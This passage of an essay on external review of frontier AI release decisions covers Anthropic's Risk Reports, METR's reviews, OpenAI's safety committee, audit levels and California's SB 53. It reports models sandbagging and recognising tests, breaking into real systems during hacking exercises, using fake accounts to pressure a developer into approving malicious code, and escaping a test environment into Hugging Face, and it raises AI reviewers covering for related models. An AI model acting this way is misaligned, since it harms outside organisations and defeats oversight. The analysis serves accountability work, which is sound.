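The misalignment part of the August report is built like a safety case, with eight numbered claims. It concerns the danger that AI systems deliberately do serious and lasting damage, e.g., by undermining safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic considers three kinds of misalignment: what it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across a broad range of situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, it breaks the risk into three factors:

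risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

The total is the sum of the three products. Anthropic describes the factors in words such as "unlikely" and does not multiply numbers.

Claim 3 supplies the first factor for the pervasive kind. It states that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found is "very unlikely", and Anthropic gives four arguments for it:

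- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes deliberately designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The company's alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

The last factor for the same kind is Claim 6, that any resulting catastrophe is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Anthropic concluded that its claims together implied a very low risk, but reported the risk as low to allow for uncertainty.

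Several mildly reassuring arguments make a strong one only if they would fail for different reasons. If a badly misaligned model has a one-in-two chance of getting past each of two independent checks, it will get past both one time in four. But if the same trick defeats both checks, the chance remains one in two. Experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones may share such a weakness, because both rely largely on tests that a model might recognise as tests.

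Anthropic addresses this in a sub-claim that models' awareness of tests only partly undermines the assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine the assessment considerably, and more so if the model is dangerous. He still accepted Claim 3 on Anthropic's definitions, though he found the second and third arguments hard to judge from outside. He rejected Claim 6 because he thought that if nobody has noticed the misalignment, probably nobody has contained it.

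The numbering lets a critic say exactly which step is wrong. A reviewer can start with Claim 1, since Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if that one did. Claim 1 holds that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It rests on tests in which they did badly at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. The verbal labels, such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", are harder to review, because two people could agree on all of this evidence and still disagree about which label fits.

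### What a company may black out

Under Anthropic's policy, the reasons for redacting a Risk Report "include but are not limited to" legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions.

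For a formal external review, Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer then comments publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any matter to a disagreement with the company. Anthropic (2025) tried this with a pilot report, showing all the redacted text to METR and an internal stress-testing team and asking both whether the redactions were appropriate. Appeal judges can similarly read sealed evidence that the public cannot.

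This arrangement lets the reviewer see the evidence while protecting trade secrets, but everyone else has to take the reviewer's word. How much that matters varies widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. But by November, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid speeding up other developers.

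METR had the right to disclose that this had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Readers therefore know that the evidence is ambiguous but cannot examine it themselves.

### Evidence that a company makes about itself

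Even a complete record has a more basic weakness, because the developer designs most of the tests, runs them, and chooses how to summarise the results. When METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. A reviewer with only the summary could not have found this mistake. METR also objected to the survey's small sample.

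Companies do sometimes report embarrassing facts. Anthropic disclosed in August that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The disclosure made Mowshowitz trust the company more, assuming it had not silently left out something worse. That assumption is reasonable, but a reviewer's job is to check it.

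Tests can also miss what a model can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools, too little time or too few attempts. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task one time in 20 will fail five attempts in a row about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and a tester who stopped there might record that it cannot do the task. After 100 attempts, the chance of seeing no success falls below 1%. Before treating a failure as evidence of safety, a reviewer needs to know what instructions, tools, time and number of attempts the model was given.

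### Tests that models recognise

A model may also behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, distinguishes two ways this could mislead testers. The model might deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or it might act safer and more cooperative than it is.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found that in some tests models now almost always recognize that they may be under evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

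Anthropic's figure for the same model is 43%, on a narrower measure. An investigator examined the model with interpretability tools, which translate some of its internal activity into readable form, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The figure is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The equivalent figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

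Neither percentage shows how far the results can be trusted, because a model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the system card gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of this effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

A model can behave worse when it believes it is in a test, although people usually worry that it will behave better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case Mythos 5 recognised that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then persuaded itself that they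 were not.

In another incident, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. Someone deciding whether to release one of those models would want to know which explanation is correct.

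Researchers can try to separate the two explanations. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and examined whether the models could distinguish tests from real use and whether they tended to. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers also need access to a model's internal workings. With that access, they could suppress the signs of test awareness inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes, which they cannot do if they can only send it messages.

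### AI systems as witnesses and clerks

AI systems now produce some of the evidence about AI systems. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. No human team could have read that many, so the realistic alternative was a much smaller search. Claude also reviewed the August report's misalignment assessment, and its review, which is included in the report, raised at least one of the concerns that Mowshowitz did.

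A model could hide or excuse the faults of other models in its family, or have the same blind spots. Anthropic's policy recommends, but does not require, that once AI can dramatically accelerate research, developers carefully consider "the possibility that much of the key evidence is suspect" because AI systems may have manipulated it. The company stated in November that it had met that threshold, so the warning is already relevant.

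A reviewer can test an AI assistant by giving it cases whose answers are known. Claude's search found the four known break-ins, which is mildly reassuring, but four is a small sample. Planting a few hundred disguised break-ins among the transcripts would give a much better estimate of how many real ones the search missed.

### Two opposed parties, and some substitutes

In a trial, the prosecution and the defence each gather evidence, question the other's witnesses and point out what the other has left out. The judge applies rules about what the jury may hear, and a court reporter takes down the exchange for the record. At Anthropic, by contrast, the staff who assess the risks also draft the Risk Report, and nobody has the job of arguing against release.

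An appointed critic helps only if they are competent and see the evidence. Poor defence lawyers and withheld evidence were among the most common reasons courts overturned death sentences after the direct appeal. A developer could likewise appoint critics and gain little from them if they were junior staff with a week to read the file.

Outside testers with their own access are the nearest substitute, but what they can find depends heavily on the kind of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could assess its reasoning but had few ways to discover a missing fact. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 through a programming interface before the model's release, and also relied on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR drafted the summary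 and approved the final text, but Anthropic could edit the summary before publishing it in the system card. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team.

Preserved logs let people correct the record later. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff noticed a set of transcripts the search had missed, and in it they found a fourth break-in, from January. If the company had deleted its logs after six months, nobody would have found it. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, points out that Anthropic did not start looking until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and questions how much the company's transcripts can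 prove. Logs are useful only if somebody reads them, and outsiders may be more motivated to read them than the company is.

Employees can supply some of the missing opposition. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches anonymously, protects them from retaliation, and bars contract terms that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. The chief executive receives internal criticism along with the draft Risk Report and must pass that criticism to the board and the trust, but the policy does not require the company to publish it. Protections can be weaker at other companies. The Future of Life Institute, for example, criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which undermined an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy.

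Anthropic has shown how a company can publish dissent. Bowman, Wagner et al. (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with a separate review by two of their colleagues and another by METR, so readers could compare the three. This falls short of a trial because all three documents started from the company's account, but it gives a later reviewer objections to follow up.

### The least a record must contain

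A usable record can be short. Georgia's trial judges answered a questionnaire of six and a half pages, while Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages and still does not record a release decision in one place. A few pages would be enough if they referred to the longer documents and contained five things:

- The criterion that the company applied, in the wording in force when testing began.
- The finding on that criterion, for the version of the model and the safeguards that users will actually get. METR's tests of Mythos 5.2, for instance, used an early snapshot.
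- The evidence for and against the finding. This includes how many attempts the testers made and with what tools, how often the model seemed to recognise a test and what difference that made, and which parts of the analysis an AI system carried out.
- Any dissent, with the company's answer. If nobody objected, the record should list who had the chance to, since silence from people who never saw the evidence means nothing.
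- The person who made the decision, and the date. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. The date should fall before the launch, because reasons that a company writes afterwards may defend a decision without having guided it.

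## Review by boards, trusts and outside evaluators

A record helps only if someone other than the decision-maker reads it and can act on it. Some governments now test AI models or require audits by law, but most reviewers of release decisions in 2026 were the company's own directors or evaluators it had invited.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a company it controlled. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation, which can earn profits for shareholders but must also pursue a stated mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after securing 20 concessions. Under one, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how the corporation develops and releases models. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release. Under another, the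 corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security.

The committee has stronger formal powers than any reviewer at Anthropic, and it has used them. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more data had delayed releases on many other occasions. He said that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted.

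The significance of the two delays depends on those details. The committee might have refused to accept a dangerous model until OpenAI fixed it, or it might have asked for another week to finish reading. Two formal requests suggest that the committee doesn't approve releases automatically, but OpenAI's lack of resistance could mean that the requests were easy to grant.

There are also doubts about the committee's independence. Kolter is the only member of the nonprofit's board who is not also on the corporation's. OpenAI had promised to name a second such director within a year of the restructuring, but had not yet done so after ten months. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website. The overlap between the boards has some advantages, since the corporation's directors hear about its plans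 early. But a director who has already approved a product's budget and launch date may find it hard to judge the launch afresh.

The committee also consists entirely of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help these directors oversee the corporation, although the nonprofit has hired people to make grants. Without staff like those Georgia gave its appeal court, OpenAI's committee depends on the company's employees to identify what it should examine.

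Last summer, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee the investigation.

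The models did this damage during testing, so a committee that reviewed only launches would have missed it. The concession covers "model development and deployment", which seems broad enough to include internal tests. But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right, or explained which decisions it counts as safety and security matters.

### Anthropic's executives, board and Trust

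Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, and decide what the company may release in light of it, before they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors can object, and could presumably replace the chief executive, but Anthropic's policy gives neither body a vote on an ordinary release.

The exception concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rival models already pose. Suppose Anthropic concluded that AI systems like its own were creating a high risk across the industry, but that it should go ahead because its rivals would create most of that risk anyway. If this argument played a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust would both have to approve the Risk Report. Anthropic would also have to explain how its models and safeguards compared with its competitors' and what it had done to warn the public. The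 extra scrutiny makes sense because every developer can make the same argument about its rivals.

But the executives' own rating of the risk determines whether they need that approval. In August, Anthropic rated the risks from misalignment and automated research as low, so it did not need to argue that its rivals were just as dangerous. Executives who wanted to avoid a vote would have reason to rate a borderline risk as low.

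The Trust has more say over outside review, since it approves the reviewers and can require a review of all or part of a Risk Report. When Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, it said that trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would elect their own successors. That makes them better placed than the executives to choose a reviewer. But a review that the Trust requests can be private, so the public may never learn what the reviewer found.

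### When Anthropic must have an outside review

Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

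The second condition makes sense because outside experts can criticise a nearly complete report without an invitation. The first is narrower than it sounds, because Anthropic could black out most of a report on a model that helps people make biological weapons, and the policy would not require an outside review unless the model had also crossed the research threshold.

The outside reviewer is the last to receive the report. Once the executives approve it, they promptly send it to the board and the Trust. The reviewer receives it within a week after that, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days of receipt. The comments could therefore appear 37 days after the directors received the report, and even longer after the executives made their decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish the outside review before the board and the Trust begin theirs, and may make this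 a requirement.

Even that change would seldom put the review before a launch, since a Risk Report mainly covers models that are already public, and the rule on outside review does not apply to the separate analyses that Anthropic publishes between reports. The main exception is a report that covers a powerful model the company is still using internally, because outside comments might then arrive in time to affect the model's release.

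On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The report presumably refers to the finding in Anthropic's share-offering documents that it had met the automated-research threshold. Meeting the threshold may have made an outside review mandatory, depending on how one reads the policy.

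Read literally, the rule did not require external review, because it applies to reports covering a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has not found that any existing model has. A broader reading rests on Anthropic's plan for what it will do at the threshold, which includes publishing Risk Reports "subject to external review" by at least one disinterested party. On that reading, its next report, due by mid-February 2027, needs a reviewer.

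Anthropic has not publicly chosen between these readings. According to Zinner, it wrote in the November filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It also deleted a sentence from earlier drafts saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The choice may make little difference to the next report, because Anthropic already has outside evaluators. It would matter more if the company came into serious disagreement with them, since it can stop inviting voluntary reviewers but would have to amend its policy to avoid a mandatory review.

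### METR's agreement with the August report

METR had already reviewed the misalignment section of the August Risk Report when Anthropic announced its finding. Three METR staff members published the review on 20 October. They called it "relatively lightweight" because it drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. The review appeared 67 days after the public report and more than four months after Anthropic released Fable 5.

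Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic had been right to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

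Similarly, when a trial judge reaches the right result for a bad reason, appeal courts sometimes affirm the judgment on other grounds that the record supports. This usually does little harm, because the judgment settles one past dispute and the parties only need to know who won.

However, a developer will soon make the same decision about a stronger model. If Anthropic's training and safeguards had justified its conclusion, much of that justification might have carried over to the next model. METR's reason weakens as models become more capable, so its agreement about the models of July 2026 is weak evidence about those of 2027.

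American courts are stricter with government agencies. Since *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), they have generally upheld an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave. If those reasons fail, the court sends the decision back, even if it can think of better ones. METR had no power to send the August report back, so Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the following month without having to repair the report's argument first.

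METR has criticised Anthropic's case in every review it has published of the 2026 Risk Reports. In its November review, it added that the public version of the August report understated how much AI progress had accelerated. The terms of that review were better than before, as METR had extensive non-public data and Anthropic could redact only information that was not already public.

### How independent is an embedded evaluator?

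Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR would have near-employee access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had also engaged the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. 春夏冬 reported that Anthropic gave the six METR staff company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

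In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No" in September, arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

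Anthropic's policy deals with part of this objection by barring formal reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. The people who carry out the review, and their superiors, also cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The policy allows friendships, and banning them might exclude most of the qualified people in a field this small. METR's published criticism is better evidence of independence than any rule about friends, since a reviewer anxious to please would be unlikely to have called the August report "far from adequate".

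The complaints about size and authority are harder to answer. Six people can examine only a small part of what Anthropic does, given that a single internal search for incidents covered 481 million transcripts. They also work at Anthropic's invitation, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism if they hope to keep their access. Publicity partly protects METR, because if Anthropic ended the arrangement soon after a harsh review, people would conclude that the review was the reason.

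Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing and verification is premature because nobody has settled what to verify. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could prove true or false. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that the model learned to pass it in training. Until there are standards, an evaluator's verdict is largely expert judgment, which readers cannot check without seeing the evidence.

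### What different kinds of audit could establish

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a more systematic version of outside review. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would have deep access to staff and to confidential information, including the inner workings of models, training processes and governance records. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels because audits can differ greatly in how much they prove.

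At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. They might conclude, for example, that a model refused dangerous requests in their tests, provided the company gave them the version it sells. AAL-2 auditors see more non-public material, depend less on the company's word and assess the organisation as a whole. They could report whether its security and release procedures work as it claims.

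AAL-3 auditors would take still less for granted, and AAL-4 auditors could rule out the company having deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues thought that neither level was yet technically or organisationally feasible. They recommended AAL-1, which they called the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

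So no audit available in early 2026 could rule out serious deception by the audited company. METR's October review seems to be near the bottom of the scale, since METR took the facts in Anthropic's report largely on trust. METR's embedded team is probably closer to AAL-2.

An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them no longer held. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a fresh review. By this standard, METR's agreement in October should have lapsed once Anthropic had a substantially more capable model.

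To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American accountants. Several of the report's 48 contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in the market they recommend, but they also know better than most people what companies currently refuse to show.

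### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which The Jerusalem Post also covered in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

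By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company faces no penalty for missing a date. It could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the January one by making a reasonable attempt to schedule a meeting. The auditors are also due to be in place a month before the standards, so at first they may have little to audit against, which is close to Cotra's objection.

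The accord could still be useful at companies that have had little outside review. Once a company appoints an auditor and a board committee puts compliance on its agenda, somebody is responsible for asking awkward questions. Anthropic and OpenAI can presumably count some of their existing arrangements towards the pledges.

### Which of these is an appeal?

Review resembles an appeal only if the reviewer can change the decision, since a reviewer without that power can only publish comments, however expert.

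| Reviewer | Who appoints it | What it sees | When it acts | Can it stop a release? | Known record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Nonprofit's board, from its own members | Not public | Before release | Yes | Two formal requests for delay |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | Risk Reports and staff criticism | After the executives approve a report | Only by refusing approval where marginal risk plays a major role | No reported refusal |
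| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | From one internal report to near-employee access | Mostly after release | No | Three critical reviews of Risk Reports |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Not yet known | No completion date | No such power announced | Hiring due by 31 December |

OpenAI's committee comes closest to hearing appeals, although its role is more like a required second approval. Nobody argues against the release in front of it, and the public does not see its reasons. Anthropic's board and Trust have a similar role when marginal risk is important to the decision. METR publishes its reasons, but Anthropic can release a model whatever METR concludes. The Georgia court had both the power to overturn a sentence and a duty to explain itself, a combination that none of these reviewers has.

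### How comment might work without power

Anthropic's chief executive thinks reputation can achieve much of what formal power can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and after a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. He believes customers and the press sometimes exert similar pressure. Embedded evaluators could spread in the same way if engineers preferred to work at companies that had them.

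Outside criticism can also influence the company through its staff, many of whom have read the full Risk Report. If METR writes that the company's monitoring is weaker than the public evidence suggests, the people who work on that monitoring can judge whether METR is right. Executives may find an outside critic easier to dismiss than several hundred colleagues who agree with the critic and could work elsewhere.

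Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny changes what a company does. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. It is less clear whether METR influenced Anthropic's finding in November that it had met the research threshold. Anthropic announced the finding five days after METR called an earlier crossing plausible, but it had already warned investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR may have influenced the company privately before then, or both may have been looking at the same data.

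Other evidence is less encouraging. Amodei's account of recruitment is a chief executive's recollection of how well his own strategy works, and he cannot observe why rivals changed their minds. METR's criticism in October did not visibly delay Anthropic's next release, which came about three weeks later. But METR had agreed that the risk was low, so the company had no strong reason to wait. Nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

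Companies that never invite a reviewer face the least reputational pressure, because nobody with inside access can criticise them. The accord could change that by bringing an auditor into all six companies, but none of the five dated commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

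## Review by governments and under statute

Even if a company never invites a reviewer, a legislature can require it to follow its published criteria, assign it a reviewer it did not choose, and fine it for breaking the rules. As of December 2026, California requires companies to follow their published criteria and fines them for violations, and the European Union has some version of all three measures. Congress has enacted none of them for frontier models.

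### A company's own framework becomes binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

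The words "comply with" matter most. A company that ignored its own safety framework used to risk only embarrassment. In California it now risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although only the state's Attorney General can sue. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with these duties.

A company must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, and how it reviews these before deploying a model. The state does not decide what the framework must demand, and the company chooses the thresholds itself. The company can also change the framework at any time, and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could apparently loosen a criterion, release a model under the new wording, and explain the change a few weeks later.

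The duty to comply also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A developer that promised 1,000 hours of testing and did 900 would have broken the law, while one that promised "appropriate" testing would be very hard to catch.

SB 53 creates a fuller record. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, by the time it releases a new frontier model. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Those summaries could cover the months before a release, which public documents often miss.

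Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, a company can be fined for failing to act on the intentions it discloses. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) therefore understates the law in concluding that it yields only "disclosure of intentions", but is right that nobody has to verify compliance. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have banned some deployments and required audits. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that a draft of SB 53 also required a yearly outside audit from 2030, but legislators dropped it. The Attorney General therefore depends on public documents, complaints and whistleblowers, whom the law protects if their job involves managing the risk of serious incidents.

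Supporters of SB 53 see its modesty as a strength. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a dilemma: regulating early may entrench bad policy, while regulating late may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also favours disclosure over pre-release approval, because researchers have not agreed on standards for dangerous behaviour. That lack of agreement is a good reason not to write detailed technical criteria into a statute, but a weaker reason to reject audits, since an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises without deciding whether they were good ones.

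### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's first public test came within six weeks. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then violated the framework, and therefore the law.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the launch.

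OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified the meaning in the report it published with the model. On its reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy. The company admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies.

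Critics disagreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI treated uncertainty in two different ways. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold for hacking but applied the associated safeguards anyway. The company also lacked a definitive measure of autonomy, but in that case it concluded that it could do without the safeguards. A framework that assigned the burden of proof for both questions would have prevented much of the argument.

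The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the release has become public since. A ruling would have been useful even if OpenAI had won, because developers would have learned how a court reads an ambiguous framework.

SB 53 gives such a court little help. It excuses a false statement made reasonably and in good faith, but has no similar excuse for failing to follow the framework. A company that honestly misread its framework could therefore still be in violation if the court rejected its reading. OpenAI now treats the Preparedness Framework as voluntary, so if critics again accuse the company of violating it, OpenAI may reply that the law no longer applies to that framework.

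### A break-in that California did not count

The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July, tested the law's reporting rules. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The last kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

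Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the break-in fell outside all of these. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company had opposed SB 53. Two weeks after the request, OpenAI's head of global affairs listed SB 53 among the laws the company "has supported".

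That official's essay, Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes the change OpenAI wants. A company would have to notify the victim promptly in writing if, during testing, its model got past another organisation's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information there. This would help the victim, but a regulator would also need a copy to notice a pattern of incidents.

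### New York and Illinois

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since enacted broadly similar laws, built around safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. The bill that the legislature first passed also prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause was vague, but it set a release criterion that the developer had not written.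 Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

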